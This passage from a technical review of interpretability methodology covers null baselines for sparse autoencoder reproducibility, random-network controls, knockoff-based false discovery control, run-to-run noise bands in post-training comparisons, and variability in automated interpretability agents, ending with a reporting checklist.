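The usual threshold of 0.7 is far above chance in 768 dimensions but would be almost useless in 32. Features can also occupy fewer dimensions than there are coordinates. If two SAEs concentrated their features in the same 128-dimensional subspace of the 768 dimensions, the chance level would rise from 0.14 to 0.34, even if the SAEs didn't agree on any individual feature.

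*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) compares every stability score with the score of random dictionaries. When training was short and reused a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in the features' activations and functions lagged behind.

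Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a similar delay in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but the average best match between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000. We would expect this if many dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost equally well and training only slowly settles on one. A researcher who stops when the loss levels off may mistake unfinished training for non-identifiability.

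Reporting the similarity score and the chance baseline separately avoids the confusion that their ratio can cause. In the small transformer, the final average similarity was 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level of 0.30. In Pythia-410M, Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but their similarity was lower, at roughly 0.5. The ratio was higher because chance is only about 0.1 in the model's 1,024 dimensions.

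A null baseline must also match the finding in other respects, such as size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, statements derived from the discovered circuits disagreed more often than those from random circuits (73.2% against 67.7%). This happened because large random circuits touch every component of the network and so always lead to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed less often.

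### Networks that have learned nothing

Random vectors are a suitable baseline for geometric similarity, but not for judging whether a feature looks meaningful. For that, researchers can compare it with features from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature, then judged whether marks on new text correctly showed where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks.

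This is likely because a random network's activations still carry information about the input words, as in the earlier sentiment probe example. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance, even though the rest of the network was trained.

A randomised network seems to be a stricter control when its weights are drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. On several measures, networks randomised this way resembled the trained Pythia network more than Pythia's actual starting weights did.

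One measure did separate trained from random networks. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks most features stayed tied to one or a few. A useful alternative hypothesis for the citation feature is that it only detects the token "v." in case names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for testing findings against explicit alternatives of this kind.

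### Testing thousands of features at once

If a researcher tests 16,384 features for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 819 will pass even if none is linked. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses *knockoffs* to control the share of false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the sentiment label.

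Enkhbayar fits a classifier to the real features and their knockoffs together, and gives each feature the score $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the real feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ its knockoff's. A feature that adds no information is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of features at or below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless features are at or above $t$. The method selects the features above the smallest $t$ for which

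$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

With $q=0.1$, at most 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries on average over repetitions. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews to test the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, and selected 129 of them.

The other 75% may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. A feature can fail because the test is too weak or because another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the features' distribution, and Enkhbayar assumes a Gaussian, which fits poorly when a feature is usually zero. The experiment used one SAE and one seed. It tests whether features predict sentiment, not whether they would reappear in another run or whether Pythia uses them, and features from a random network might well pass too.

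### Checking function as well as geometry

A latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a decoder vector that closely matches a known feature and still never be active when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found this in a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features had such a latent, with a cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, only 2 did.

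One cause of false matches is the common practice of ignoring the sign of the cosine. The toy network sometimes placed two features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the sign is ignored, an SAE feature with the decoder vector (−1, 0) matches both perfectly, although it is active only for the second. Using the signed cosine removes this problem, but the encoder can still fail to activate a feature whose decoder vector is right. Comparing activations on the same inputs detects both problems.

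A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well and still learn the wrong dictionary of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on artificial activations with known features, where the SAEs had the right number of dictionary entries and the right sparsity. Three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. It is therefore useful to test a method on data with known features before applying it to a language model.

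### Measuring a change against run-to-run noise

Many researchers study the effects of *post-training* (further training after a model has learned to predict text) by comparing one checkpoint from before it with one from after. Some of the difference may be specific to that run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much by training Qwen3-1.7B several times with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

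One study compared versions of a model by applying the original model's SAEs to two layers of each version and listing the 10,000 pairs of features that were most strongly active together. The distance between two versions is one minus the Jaccard index of their lists. The distances between runs of the same method form a *noise band*, and a change stands out if the original model is farther from a run than any two runs are from each other.

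| Method | Distance between runs | Distance from the original model | Runs beyond the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT effect is about 18 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs, but that doesn't make the p-value tiny. Suppose SFT had no effect beyond run-to-run noise, so the original model was like one more run. With $k$ reruns, each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the outlier, so the strongest possible result is $p\le1/(k+1)$. The four seeded SFT reruns can therefore give no better than 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, all of which fell beyond the band, which gives $p\le1/21$. Comparing two methods requires fewer runs. All four SFT runs moved farther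 from the original model than any of the four DPO runs, which has a probability of at most 1/35 if the methods don't differ.

Training can have a consistent effect even when a result falls inside the band. Suppose each run changes a share $x$ of the list in the same way as every other run, plus a share $y$ of its own. Each run is then about $x+y$ from the original, while two runs are about $2y$ apart, so the result falls outside the band only if $x$ is larger than $y$. The distances for SFT imply that about 70% of each run's changes are common to all runs. For DPO the figure is about half, although only one run fell outside the band. Some of these common changes may involve pairs near the cut-off of 10,000, which any small disturbance could remove from the list.

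Two other controls changed the conclusions. In the original model, the top 1% of active features in the later layer accounted for 43% of the joint activity. The GRPO model was about equally concentrated, so anyone who examined only that model could have mistaken the concentration for an effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers also had to withdraw a claim that DPO's effect grew with training, because they had built some of the lists on different types of GPU, which shifted the distances by about as much as a new seed would.

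### Repeating an automated analysis

Researchers increasingly use language models to interpret other models, which adds another source of variation. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), an automated agent tried to find the hidden rules that two small models used to decide whether to buy a car. The agent ran five times on each model. It found the rule about the car's year every time, but it never found the full rule involving fuel economy, interior and horsepower. Its answers for that second rule predicted between 47% and 87% of new decisions correctly.

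Wang and colleagues drop the best and worst of the five runs and average the rest, which gives 70% here. This makes the accuracy estimate more reliable, but it doesn't produce a single explanation. The agent saw only ten of the model's decisions and scores for how much each attribute mattered, and several rules may fit that evidence. Some of the variation could therefore come from non-identifiability instead of randomness in the agent.

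An agent's runs can also agree because its underlying model remembers published results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses. Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit and their roles without running any experiments. To test whether the agent used its evidence, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions. Its accuracy fell substantially only when the scrambled share exceeded 70%. This suggests the agent did use the evidence, though memory may have helped when the noise was moderate.

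Scores for feature descriptions also vary with the example texts used. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) drew new example texts for the same features of a Pythia-160M SAE and measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. This share was at most 0.35 for four kinds of score and about zero for two of them. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but for three of the four kinds, the ten highest-scoring features in different draws overlapped no more than expected by chance. Anyone who selects features by their scores should therefore repeat the draw.

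Benchmarks for whole SAEs have a similar problem. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the measures in SAEBench, a standard test suite, on a fixed SAE and tested them on artificial data. He recommends dropping two of the measures.

### When a network is trained only once

Retraining a large language model even five times is usually too expensive. Researchers can use cheaper substitutes, but each tests a narrower claim:

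| Substitute | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the SAE | Whether the feature depends on the SAE's seed | Whether another network would have it |
| Fine-tune from several seeds | Whether fine-tuning has a consistent effect | Anything fixed by the shared pretrained weights |
| Train smaller copies from several seeds | Whether the training method reliably produces the finding | Whether the finding holds at full size |
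| Split the data and analyse each part | Whether the finding depends on particular texts | Variation between networks |

Researchers often follow features through fine-tuning by retraining an SAE at each checkpoint. This can be misleading, because retraining moves the SAE's features even if the network stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides data for a control that retrains the SAE on activations from the unchanged network. Movement beyond the amount seen in this control is better evidence that the network changed. The control uses 12 seeds per layer, but according to its documentation, these repeat the SAE's training and not the fine-tuning.

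The most informative practical plan is probably to train many small networks to estimate how often a finding recurs, then look for it in the large one. If the large network has it, the finding is not limited to small models. But with only one run at full size, we can't estimate how often it would recur at that size.

### What to report

Song and colleagues argue that papers on SAEs should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction. For findings of any kind, a short list would let readers judge the evidence:

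- the exact claim, and whether it concerns one network or a way of training networks
- the changes that count as harmless, such as reordering or rotation
- the number of new analyses, SAEs and networks, counted separately
- what each seed controlled, including data order and choice of prompts
- the matching rule and threshold, and whether the researchers chose them in advance
- the raw score beside its null baseline, and the result for a random network where that applies
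- the number of successes and attempts, with an interval based on runs
- the result of at least one functional test
- how many features or circuits the researchers examined before choosing the ones they report
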